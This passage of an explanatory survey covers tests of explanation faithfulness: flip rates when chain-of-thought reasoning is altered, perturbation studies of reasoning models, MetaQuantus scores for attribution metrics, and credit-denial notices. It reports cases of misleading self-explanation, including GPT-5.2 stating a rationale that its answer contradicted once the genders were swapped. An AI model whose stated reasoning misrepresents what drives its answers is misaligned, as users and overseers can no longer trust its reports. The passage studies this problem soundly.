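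| 1 | Might interfere with the reasoning, but does not remove support for an answer |
| 2 | Clearly weakens, removes or reverses support for an answer, without clearly supporting another option |
| 3 | Clearly shifts support to another option on the list |

Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for the total mass of 25 grams of salt in 1,000 grams of water. Changing the water to 500 grams changes the correct answer from 1,025 grams to 525 grams. If 525 is not among the options, the alteration has a strength of 2, because it removes support for the original answer without supporting another option.

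An alteration can also change the meaning of a sentence greatly but have little effect on the answer. One question is about what happens to bacon left too long on a hot stove. Calling bacon a vegetable in the reasoning is a glaring error, but it doesn't affect whether the bacon burns.

One person rated 96 altered questions and 96 altered pieces of reasoning, and a second rated 18 of each. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.855 for questions and 0.649 for reasoning, where 1 is perfect agreement. For altered reasoning that the first rater had scored 1 or 2, the middle of the scale, agreement was only 0.192, so ratings at the ends of the scale are much more reliable.

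The team then had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rate the alterations using the same criteria and a few examples. Its ratings correlated with the main annotator's at 0.888 for reasoning and 0.885 for questions. Embedding distance, which converts each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compares the lists, had correlations of −0.056 and −0.096. It fails here because it compares the two texts without using the question or the options.

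Le and colleagues used the judge to rate sets of altered reasoning that Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) had made for *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. Over half of the alterations had a strength of 0 or 1, and for most models under a tenth had a strength of 3. A careful reader should therefore usually expect the answer to stay the same, but without a measure of strength, an unchanged answer could count as evidence that the model ignores its reasoning.

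### Flip rates

The flip rate at strength s is the share of alterations of that strength that change the model's answer:

FR(s) = (number of changed answers at strength s) / (number of alterations at strength s).

Le and colleagues call FR(0) robust self-consistency, where lower is better, and FR(3) responsive self-consistency, where higher is better. Their overall score is FR(3) − FR(0).

These percentages are the results for Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. FR(0) can be calculated from the other two figures.

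| Altered text | FR(0) | FR(3) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | about 15 | about 84 | 68.5 |
| Reasoning | about 4 | about 29 | 24.7 |

A model that never changes its answer scores 0 (0 − 0), and so does a model that always changes it (100 − 100). A model that changes its answer at random 40% of the time also scores about 0. Subtracting one flip rate from the other therefore avoids the fault in the product score for class activation maps, which gave a constant explainer half the maximum score. However, the difference doesn't show how high the two rates are. Flip rates of 4% and 29% differ by 25 points, as do rates of 70% and 95%, so both rates need to be reported.

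A strong alteration to the question usually makes a different option correct, so a capable model should change its answer. But a strong alteration to the reasoning leaves the question unchanged, so the original answer is still correct and the model can recover it by ignoring the error. Because of this difference, the table does not show that Llama's explanations are nearly three times as consistent when the question changes, and Le and colleagues recommend comparing models only on the same type of alteration.

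In one of their own examples, a model correctly answered that a red giant burns at a cooler temperature than an ordinary star. When the reasoning was altered to state that a red giant had gained hydrogen and become smaller and hotter, the model kept its answer. This counts as a failure of responsiveness, although most users would prefer the correct answer.

The way the team obtained the answers also affects the comparison. For altered questions, the model chose an option without writing any reasoning, so the main results for questions depend on the explanation only through the judge's ratings. The flip rates were similar when the team let the model reason first. For altered reasoning, the team changed only one step and kept the later steps, which sometimes still stated the original answer. Each model had also answered the questions the same way with and without reasoning, so it may have had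 little need for the reasoning.

Strong alterations to reasoning were scarce. The sampled questions had about 4.7 steps each, which suggests around 1,100 altered versions for each model and set of questions. If a tenth of those were strong alterations, there were about 110. With 100 cases, a flip rate of 29% has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. The gap between 29% and 84% is far too large to be due to chance, but many of the smaller gaps between models could be.

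Le and colleagues tested four small models, all from 2024 or earlier. The models may also have memorised some questions during training, which would make them less likely to detect a change. The team suggests this as a reason why Llama 3.2 3B scored only 12.6 overall for altered questions about sports, but 96.0 for altered reasoning.

### Why an answer can survive a strong alteration

When researchers insert a mistake into a model's written reasoning, the model may keep its answer because it ignores the reasoning or because it notices the mistake and corrects it. A flip rate counts both cases as unresponsive. But if the model writes that a number was wrong and recalculates the answer, the full text still accounts for the answer.

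Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, separated these cases by altering one step, deleting everything after it and making the model continue. These are their results for Gemma 2 9B on questions it had originally answered correctly:

| Questions | Ignored the mistake | Corrected it | Followed it to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
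| Hard reasoning | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The model followed mistakes more often on tasks it found harder, and the type of mistake mattered much less. For example, altered numbers led to wrong answers in 3.9% of cases in school mathematics, but in 64.5% of cases in a harder arithmetic task.

The last column of the table is much more reliable than the other two. Two people who checked 500 continuations agreed in every case on whether the mistake had led to a wrong answer. But when Jia and Mu reworded the instructions to their language-model judge, it classed anywhere from 4.0% to 89.2% of the remaining continuations as ignoring the mistake.

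Models trained to reason at length recover from most alterations to their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the reasoning of nine open models at five points and sampled eight continuations each time. The alterations ranged from harmless rewording to random characters, unrelated Wikipedia text and false mathematical facts. In most settings, at least five of the eight continuations still reached a correct answer for nearly all the problems.

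On mathematics problems, harmless rewording reduced accuracy most consistently, the reverse of the order expected in a graded test. The team found that rewording cut the share of sentences expressing doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", from about 15% to about 8%. Most models then also wrote much shorter reasoning, so they had fewer chances to catch their own errors.

The comparison is not quite even, because rewording changed all the reasoning up to that point, while the other alterations changed only one step. But it shows that an alteration can change how a model works even when it preserves the meaning of every step and so would score 0 on a strength scale based only on meaning.

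In Le and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the models had to choose an option straight after the altered reasoning and could not write a correction first. The models' flip rates for reasoning may therefore be weak evidence of how a newer reasoning model would behave.

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 more recent models by deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time. When the models judged whether a film review was positive or negative, a deletion changed GPT-5.4's answer 0.1% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6's 14.8% of the time and o4-mini's 88.3% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning like GPT-5.4's decorative and reasoning like o4-mini's genuine.

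The figures may be low simply because the steps are redundant. GPT-5.4 wrote five steps about a review that said "very, very slow", and almost every step gave a reason to call the review negative. Deleting one left plenty of support for the same answer, so the deletion would probably have a strength of 0 or 1 on Le and colleagues' scale. If so, the model was right to keep its answer, and the unchanged answer is weak evidence of whether it used the reasoning as a whole.

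The o4-mini figures are suspicious for a different reason. When the model saw only one of its own sentences, it repeated its original answer 1.6% of the time. There were two possible answers, so random guessing should have matched the original about half the time. Many replies may have contained no readable answer, and counting those as changed answers would make the model look far more dependent on each sentence than it was.

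### Flips that would have happened anyway

Subtracting FR(0) matters because language models change their answers for trivial reasons. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning altered 14.1% of the answers. The difference is about seven questions, which could easily be chance, so the changes after the gender swap may not reflect gender bias.

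Yang and colleagues recommend making the harmless rewording about as long as the alteration under test, since larger edits tend to change more answers. FR(0) is a less careful control. Le and colleagues produced their altered questions by asking a language model to introduce a mistake, so their strength-0 questions include mistakes that the judge considered harmless. One question compared a litre of iron nails with a litre of feathers, and the edit made it two litres of nails. The nails were still heavier, but the edit changed the question more than a rewording would.

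The flip rate has to be measured separately from accuracy. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) reports that a large Gemma model's accuracy stayed steady under edits that preserved the meaning, while individual answers kept switching between right and wrong. If 50 answers become wrong and 50 others become right, accuracy does not change.

Flip rates also miss changes in confidence, so Yang and colleagues prefer to compare the probabilities of all the options.

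For open-ended replies, researchers can instead sample many responses and measure how often a behaviour occurs. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt. One model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the team renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently misled it.

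Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moves by at most 15. They exclude edits in between. The wide gap is useful because the difference in rates between two samples of 30 can have a standard error of up to 13 points, so chance alone could often produce a shift of more than 15 points, but very rarely one of 50.

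### Using the explanation to predict the answer

One test of an explanation is whether someone who reads it can predict which changes to the question will alter the model's answer and which will not. This covers robustness and responsiveness together, because a good explanation has to identify both kinds of change. It is also more direct than measuring how often altered questions flip the answer, which hardly uses what the explanation says.

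Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a similar question, with and without seeing the explanation. The score is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

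If explanations raise the accuracy of predicting a model's answers from 80% to 85%, they remove a quarter of the errors and score 0.25. A model gains nothing by never changing its answer, because its behaviour is then easy to predict without an explanation. An explanation that is the same for every question should also score about 0.

The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, so they contained information about the models' behaviour. But 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue towards four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the team swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

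The size of the change matters here too. Mayne and colleagues used real records that differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. If a question differs too much from the original, predicting the answer requires knowing the model's other beliefs. A model might explain its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, but this does not help anyone predict whether it would answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill.

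The type of change may also affect how useful explanations appear. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) keeps the explanations the same and compares sets of follow-up questions made with different perturbation methods, to find the set on which explanations help most.

### Consistency is not faithfulness

Even perfect flip rates would not establish that the written reasoning describes the model's internal computation. Suppose a model recognises a science question from its training data, recalls the answer, and then writes a sensible explanation. If a strong change to the question leads the model to recall a different fact, its answer will change as the explanation implies, even though the explanation played no part in producing the answer. Le and colleagues accept this limit and claim only to measure self-consistency.

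*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that many tests described as measuring faithfulness have the same limit, because they only examine a model's outputs. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replies that if changing part of the input changes the output, researchers have learned something the model depends on and can check whether the explanation mentions it. It adds that looking inside a model does not guarantee a better test, since one method for reading a model's knowledge from its internal activity often picked up unrelated features.

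Tutek and colleagues object to editing the written reasoning because the model may still use a fact that has been deleted from the text. They instead retrain the model to make one reasoning step less likely, check that its other abilities remain intact, and ask for the answer without written reasoning. If the answer changes, the model probably relied on the information in that step. If the answer stays the same, the step may have been irrelevant, the retraining may have failed, or the model may have had another way to reach the answer.

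## How far the tests themselves can be trusted

Researchers compare explanation methods using metrics, which are formulas that score each method. Metrics for the same property often disagree. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, trained a small network on handwritten digits pasted onto photographs and scored three explanation methods with two metrics of faithfulness. Plain gradient maps came first on one metric and last on the other.

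Metrics for written explanations have the same problem. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness metrics to explanations for common-sense questions, using four language models and 310 questions for each. The metrics disagreed on 48% of the explanations. The first metric was more lenient, but that explains only part of the disagreement. On average, 104 explanations per model passed only the first metric and 46 passed only the second. If the metrics had differed only in strictness, no explanation would have passed only the second.

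### How common robustness and responsiveness tests are

Dembinsky and colleagues read 866 papers in full to find their 362 publications on metrics, few of which concern robustness or responsiveness:

| Group of metrics | Publications |
|---|---|
| Comparing explanations with an answer known or annotated in advance | 119 |
| Removing features in order of importance | 75 |
| Comparing explanations of neighbouring inputs | 19 |
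| Resisting deliberate attacks on the input | 10 |
| Randomising the model's weights | 5 |
| Comparing explanations of different outputs | 5 |
| Randomising the training labels | 2 |

These figures count proposals, not use. If a hundred teams adopted a metric without altering it, it would still count once.

The largest group includes many tests that compare a heat map with regions marked by people. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that such tests tend to measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. They also found that few metrics of any kind have a clear threshold for a good score, and they suggest comparing each result with that of a naive or random explanation.

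### Applying the two requirements to the metrics

Hedström and colleagues applied the same idea to the metrics themselves. Their framework, MetaQuantus, requires a metric to resist minor perturbations, which leave the predicted class unchanged, and to react to disruptive ones, which change it. After each perturbation, the software computes a new explanation and the metric scores it.

The perturbations affect either the image or the network:

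- **Input noise** adds a random number to every pixel. The number lies between −0.001 and 0.001 for a minor perturbation and between 0 and 1 for a disruptive one.
- **Weight noise** multiplies every weight by a random number from a bell curve centred on 1. The spread is 0.001 for a minor perturbation and 2 for a disruptive one. At the higher setting, between a quarter and a third of the weights change sign, depending on whether 2 is the variance or the standard deviation.

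Hedström and colleagues offer these settings as examples to be adjusted for each dataset and model. A fixed setting may not have the intended effect on every image, because some images keep their predicted class under much more noise than others.

MetaQuantus then calculates four scores from 0 to 1:

1. **Steady scores.** A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which looks for a consistent difference between paired numbers, compares the metric's scores before and after a minor perturbation. The result is the p-value, averaged over repeated perturbations. A high p-value means that the test found little sign of a difference.
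2. **Changed scores.** The same test compares scores before and after a disruptive perturbation. The result is 1 minus the average p-value.
3. **Steady ranking.** This is the share of cases in which an explanation method keeps its rank among the methods after a minor perturbation.
4. **Worse scores.** This is the share of cases in which a disruptive perturbation makes the metric's score worse.

The overall score is the average of the four. In 2023 the team tested ten metrics on ImageNet, using 206 images, a ResNet-18 network and three explanation methods. These are the overall scores, averaged over input noise and weight noise:

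| Metric | What it checks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Flipping | How fast the class score falls when the highest-rated pixels go first | 0.698 |
| Model parameter randomisation | How much the map changes when the weights are random | 0.697 |
| Sparseness | Whether a few pixels hold most of the attribution | 0.636 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Robustness, relative to the size of the input change | 0.615 |
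| Max-sensitivity | Robustness, as the largest change in the map | 0.610 |
| Random Logit | Whether maps for two classes differ | 0.604 |
| Relevance Mass Accuracy | How much of the attribution lies on the object | 0.580 |
| Complexity | How widely the attribution is spread | 0.562 |
| Pointing-Game | Whether the hottest pixel lies on the object | 0.537 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | Whether attributions track the effect of removing random groups of pixels | 0.480 |

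The standard deviations range from 0.03 to 0.10, so the difference of 0.005 between the two robustness measures is too small to be meaningful. The scores may differ for newer networks and other explanation methods.

### What a score of 0.6 means

A metric that always returned the same value would score 0.5. Its scores would never differ, so the p-value would be 1 for both kinds of perturbation, which gives 1 for steady scores and 0 for changed scores. The ranking would never change, which gives another 1, and no score would ever get worse, which gives another 0. Hedström and colleagues ran a similar check with a metric that returned the same list of scores before and after every perturbation, and got exactly these four values.

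A metric that returned random numbers would score slightly less, about 0.46, which is the average of four scores. When nothing has really changed, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the first two scores would both be about 0.5. With three explanation methods, each would keep its rank a third of the time by chance, so the third score would be about 0.33. The metric's values would get worse half the time, so the fourth would be about 0.5.

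| Metric | Steady scores | Changed scores | Steady ranking | Worse scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Random numbers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Faithfulness Correlation, input noise | 0.518 | 0.550 | 0.342 | 0.470 | 0.470 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate, weight noise | 0.498 | 0.485 | 0.895 | 0.498 | 0.594 |
| Max-sensitivity, weight noise | 0.454 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0.023 | 0.600 |
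| Pixel-Flipping, weight noise | 0.515 | 1.000 | 0.719 | 0.863 | 0.774 |

On ImageNet, Faithfulness Correlation was almost indistinguishable from a random number generator. It did somewhat better on handwritten digits, where its overall score was 0.540 and disruptive input noise worsened 58% of its scores.

The behaviour of p-values also limits how high a good metric can score. Many metrics draw random samples, so their results vary slightly even when nothing has changed. Their average p-value after a minor perturbation should be about 0.5, and most of them got that. Such a metric would average only 0.875 even with perfect results on the other three scores. On a scale from 0.5 to 0.875, max-sensitivity's 0.610 is about three tenths of the way up and Pixel-Flipping's 0.698 is about halfway.

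Very precise metrics can do even worse on steady scores. Suppose a metric's score rises from 0.700 to 0.701 for every image. The change is trivial but always in the same direction, so with 50 images the p-value is practically zero. This probably happened to the Complexity metric, which scored only 0.170 for steady scores even though minor input noise never changed its ranking of the methods.

Pointing-Game shows why the four scores are more useful than their average. With weight noise on handwritten digits, it scored 1, 0, 1 and 0, the same as a metric that never changes. The team attributes Pointing-Game's poor responsiveness to the boxes that mark the object, because a large box is likely to contain the map's highest-valued pixel even if the map is poor. For the digits, the box covered about 35% of the image.

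### When disruption improves a score

Max-sensitivity's score of 0.023 means only 2.3% of its ratings got worse after the team scrambled the ImageNet network's weights. Nearly all the others improved, since the metric's perfect result for changed scores shows that its ratings did not stay about the same. Max-sensitivity therefore rated the damaged network's explanations as more robust than the working network's. The same happened on the three smaller datasets, where between 0.4% and 8% of the ratings got worse.

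This is not necessarily a fault in max-sensitivity, because a damaged network may well have steadier explanations than a working one. But the result shows that good robustness is not evidence that the network has learned anything.

It's harder to explain why the local Lipschitz estimate behaved so differently from max-sensitivity, with 0.498 on ImageNet and 0.789 on handwritten digits. The two formulas differ only in what they divide by. In this study, max-sensitivity divides by the size of the image, which weight noise does not affect. The Lipschitz estimate divides by the size of the added noise, which is nearly constant for random noise on an image with thousands of pixels. So with the same input noise, the two measures should almost always agree on whether an explanation has become more or less robust. The gap probably comes from the type or strength of noise the team used for each measure,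 or from the software.

The fourth score also rests on a doubtful assumption, that an explanation should get a worse rating when the model is damaged. When the earlier linear model's weights change from (3, 1) to (−2, 5), the gradient remains a perfect explanation, so infidelity is correctly zero before and after. MetaQuantus would give infidelity 0 for whether its scores changed and 0 for whether they got worse. For this explanation, a metric that was always right would therefore do no better than one that always returned the same value.

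Hedström and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They argue that an ideal metric would rate disrupted explanations lower, but they do not expect real metrics to score close to 1 on this part of the test.

### Reliability and validity

MetaQuantus tests whether a metric is reliable, meaning that it behaves consistently, but it cannot test whether the metric is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to. For example, counting the bright pixels in a heat map is perfectly repeatable, but the count doesn't measure faithfulness. Hedström and colleagues make the same distinction and note that checking validity would require true explanations, which researchers lack.

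For a linear model, the gradient correctly describes how the output responds to each feature, so a metric of faithfulness to local behaviour should rate it highly. *The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Prediction Change, a metric that replaces features with baseline values in order of importance and measures how the model's score changes. On linear models for credit records and photographs of skin lesions, the metric rated the gradient only marginally above random attributions.

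Prediction Change counts an error when replacing the top-ranked feature with its baseline value doesn't lower the model's score. For the model 3x₁ + x₂ at the point (−1, 1), with a baseline of zero, the gradient (3, 1) ranks x₁ first. Replacing x₁ with zero raises the score from −2 to 1, so the metric counts an error. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives (−3, 1), which ranks x₂ first. Replacing x₂ with zero lowers the score by 1, so this explanation passes. Both explanations are correct, but Prediction Change tests only the kind that describes the difference from the baseline.

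Iselborn and colleagues' alternative, Directed Prediction Change, reverses the sign of a change when the attribution and the replacement point in opposite directions. This fixes the example but does not correct for the size of the replacement. At the point (0.1, 2), replacing x₁ moves the score by only 0.3, while replacing x₂ moves it by 2. The new metric would still give a better score for ranking x₂ first, although the model responds three times as strongly to x₁ as to x₂.

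Infidelity can handle both kinds of explanation if researchers choose suitable perturbations, but it relies on random samples. Iselborn and colleagues found that its results varied a lot between runs unless they used many samples. With 640 samples per explanation, infidelity took an average of 4,925 seconds on the skin images, compared with 594 for the new metric. Yeh and colleagues used more than 640 samples in their smoothing experiments, so sampling error should be a smaller concern there.

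Saifullah and colleagues compared 17 metrics on models that process documents, and they also found Infidelity unreliable, along with another metric called Monotonicity. Several of the other faithfulness metrics agreed moderately or strongly with one another, which is encouraging but doesn't establish that they are valid. Metrics that all remove features and measure the change in the model's score may share the same errors, such as counting a change caused by an unfamiliar input as evidence that the removed features were important.

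### Choosing settings that favour a method

Even a valid metric leaves researchers with choices, and they can make those choices after seeing the results. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, studied a removal test that deletes pixels from the most important to the least and adds up the model's scores along the way. A low total is good. On handwritten digits, they compared gradient maps, Kernel SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) using two common ways of replacing the deleted pixels:

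| Replacement | Gradient | Kernel SHAP | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 20.23 | 23.94 | 25.19 |
| Blurring | 22.96 | 24.87 | 19.31 |

LRP went from last to first. A researcher promoting LRP could report only the blurred version, and few readers would object to blurring.

The team then searched 18 combinations of settings for each dataset. They varied how many pixels to delete at a time, how to replace them and whether to rescale the attributions. (Rescaling should make no difference, because it does not change the order of the pixels, so there may be only nine distinct combinations.) For small chest X-rays, they found settings under which each method came first:

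| Settings | Gradient | Kernel SHAP | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 23.28 | 22.06 | 21.31 |
| Chosen to favour the gradient | 19.61 | 19.99 | 25.86 |
| Chosen to favour Kernel SHAP | 19.95 | 19.55 | 26.42 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 47.42 | 45.30 | 43.53 |

The gradient and Kernel SHAP differ by only about 2%, but LRP clearly moves between first and last place. The ranking was harder to manipulate on other datasets. On ImageNet and a set of clothing pictures, the gradient came first in every comparison the team reported.

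The team also searched separately for the settings that gave each method its lowest score. LRP's score on digits fell 69%, from 25.20 to 7.86, but part of this drop is only a change of units. In one comparison on digits, all three methods' scores fell to 48% of their usual values. Deleting 56 pixels at a time instead of 28 would produce the same drop, because it reduces the number of intervals in the total from 27 to 13. If LRP's best score also came from the larger steps, the real improvement was about 35%.

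As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank, which is a method's average rank across every combination of settings. Across all four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41, where lower is better. Averaging makes a method less likely to rank first because of one favorable setting, but it takes much more computing, and researchers still have to decide which settings to include.

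The published ranks need checking, however. For clothing pictures, LRP has an average rank of 0.33 with a standard deviation of zero, which would mean that it came second under every combination. But it came last under at least two combinations in the printed scores.

Hedström and colleagues found little difference among 12 settings of Faithfulness Correlation on ImageNet. This is weak evidence that the choice of settings matters little, because the metric's rankings there were close to chance and may have been equally uninformative under all 12.

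Another safeguard is to choose the settings by a rule that does not involve the explanations. To select replacement values for documents, Saifullah and colleagues replaced between 10% and 80% of the features at random and measured how well the models still performed. They could do this before comparing any explanation methods, so the rule gave them no opportunity to favour one.

Wickstrøm and colleagues left robustness tests for future work, but those tests have as many settings, including the amount of noise, the number of samples and the way of comparing explanations. The search method also affects the results, as the gap between random sampling and Huang and colleagues' genetic algorithm showed. Dembinsky and colleagues raise a related concern about methods that optimise a metric while generating explanations. A good score on that metric is then not independent evidence of quality.

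### What could justify one test over another

Better measurement would not settle every disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. It requires an explanation to describe the model accurately but doesn't specify what the explanation claims. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, for example, test different claims, so both can be valid even when they rank explanations in opposite orders.

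They rewrite eight existing criteria in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. Each part is a choice that should be justified, and they suggest looking for reasons in the kind of explanation, the rules that govern it and the purpose it serves.

Their case study is the notice that US lenders must send to applicants they turn down. The rules do not prescribe a method for selecting the reasons given in the notice, but those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. A procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in risk score among the factors, and names the factors with the largest shares.

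The choice of reference profile is fairly easy to justify. The bank's researchers illustrate their procedure with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every factor. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short of approval, not how they differ from an excellent candidate. An example method in the official guidance supports this, since it compares applicants with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark.

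Deciding what to do is harder when factors act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments independently add 3, and recent credit enquiries independently add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the joint factors, so a notice giving the two largest reasons names late payments and enquiries. But correcting either joint factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender's record of credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

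Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing. Neither factor would appear in the notice, although together they caused the penalty. Shanklin and colleagues do not offer a rule that handles both cases, but they argue that anyone who uses the Shapley ranking should explain why it suits the purpose of the notice.

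Their framework covers tests of faithfulness on a fixed model, but robustness tests involve similar choices. Applicants see a lender's stated reasons, not the attributions, so the lender has good reason to compare pairs of realistic applicants and count how often the stated reasons differ. An average over applicants would then be more relevant than the worst case a search can find, though the worst case matters more for a system that faces deliberate attacks.

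The purpose of the notices can also justify a particular test of responsiveness. US legislators intended them partly to discourage discrimination, reasoning that lenders who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. An auditor could train one model that uses a protected characteristic and another that does not, then check whether the notices differ for applicants the first model refuses because of that characteristic.
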